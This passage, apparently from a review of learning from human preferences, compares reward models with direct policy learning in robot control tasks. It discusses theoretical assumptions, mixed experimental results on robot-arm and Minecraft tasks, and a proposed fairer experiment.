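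### Robots and control

The theoretical case for a reward model looks stronger in control than in language. Nika and colleagues extend their comparison to tasks with many steps, where they expect the policy to need more features than the reward. Swamy and colleagues give the example of a maze, where a reward model only has to recognise routes that reach the exit without passing through walls, while learning the policy directly requires comparisons that settle which way to turn in every square.

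Nika and colleagues' extension applies only when each action always has the same result. That excludes a robot whose wheels can slip, because the same command can leave it in different places. They also assume that how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there follows a simple formula, but a neural network controlling a robot may not follow it.

The experiments don't show the advantage we would expect from this argument. Contrastive preference learning, which trains a policy directly from preferences between clips of behaviour, beat a reward-model baseline on most simulated robot-arm tasks with state readings, but had mixed results with human comparisons. The small *Minecraft* study of Deep COACH and Deep TAMER did not establish which was better.

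The robot-arm result may reflect the test setup more than the difference between the two routes. Both methods learned from a fixed set of recordings, so the reward model never scored new behaviour, which is its main use in the online language-model experiments. The synthetic labels also favoured the direct method. Systems such as PEBBLE use a reward model to score new behaviour, but Lee and colleagues did not compare PEBBLE with a direct method.

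A more informative experiment would give both methods the same human comparisons and let both collect new behaviour in a simulator. The direct method would need people to judge some of that behaviour, while the reward model could score all of it. If reward models help in control for the reason Swamy and colleagues suggest, their advantage should grow when tasks take more steps but the goal stays just as easy to recognise. The advantage might be smaller on a physical robot, where practice is harder to collect.
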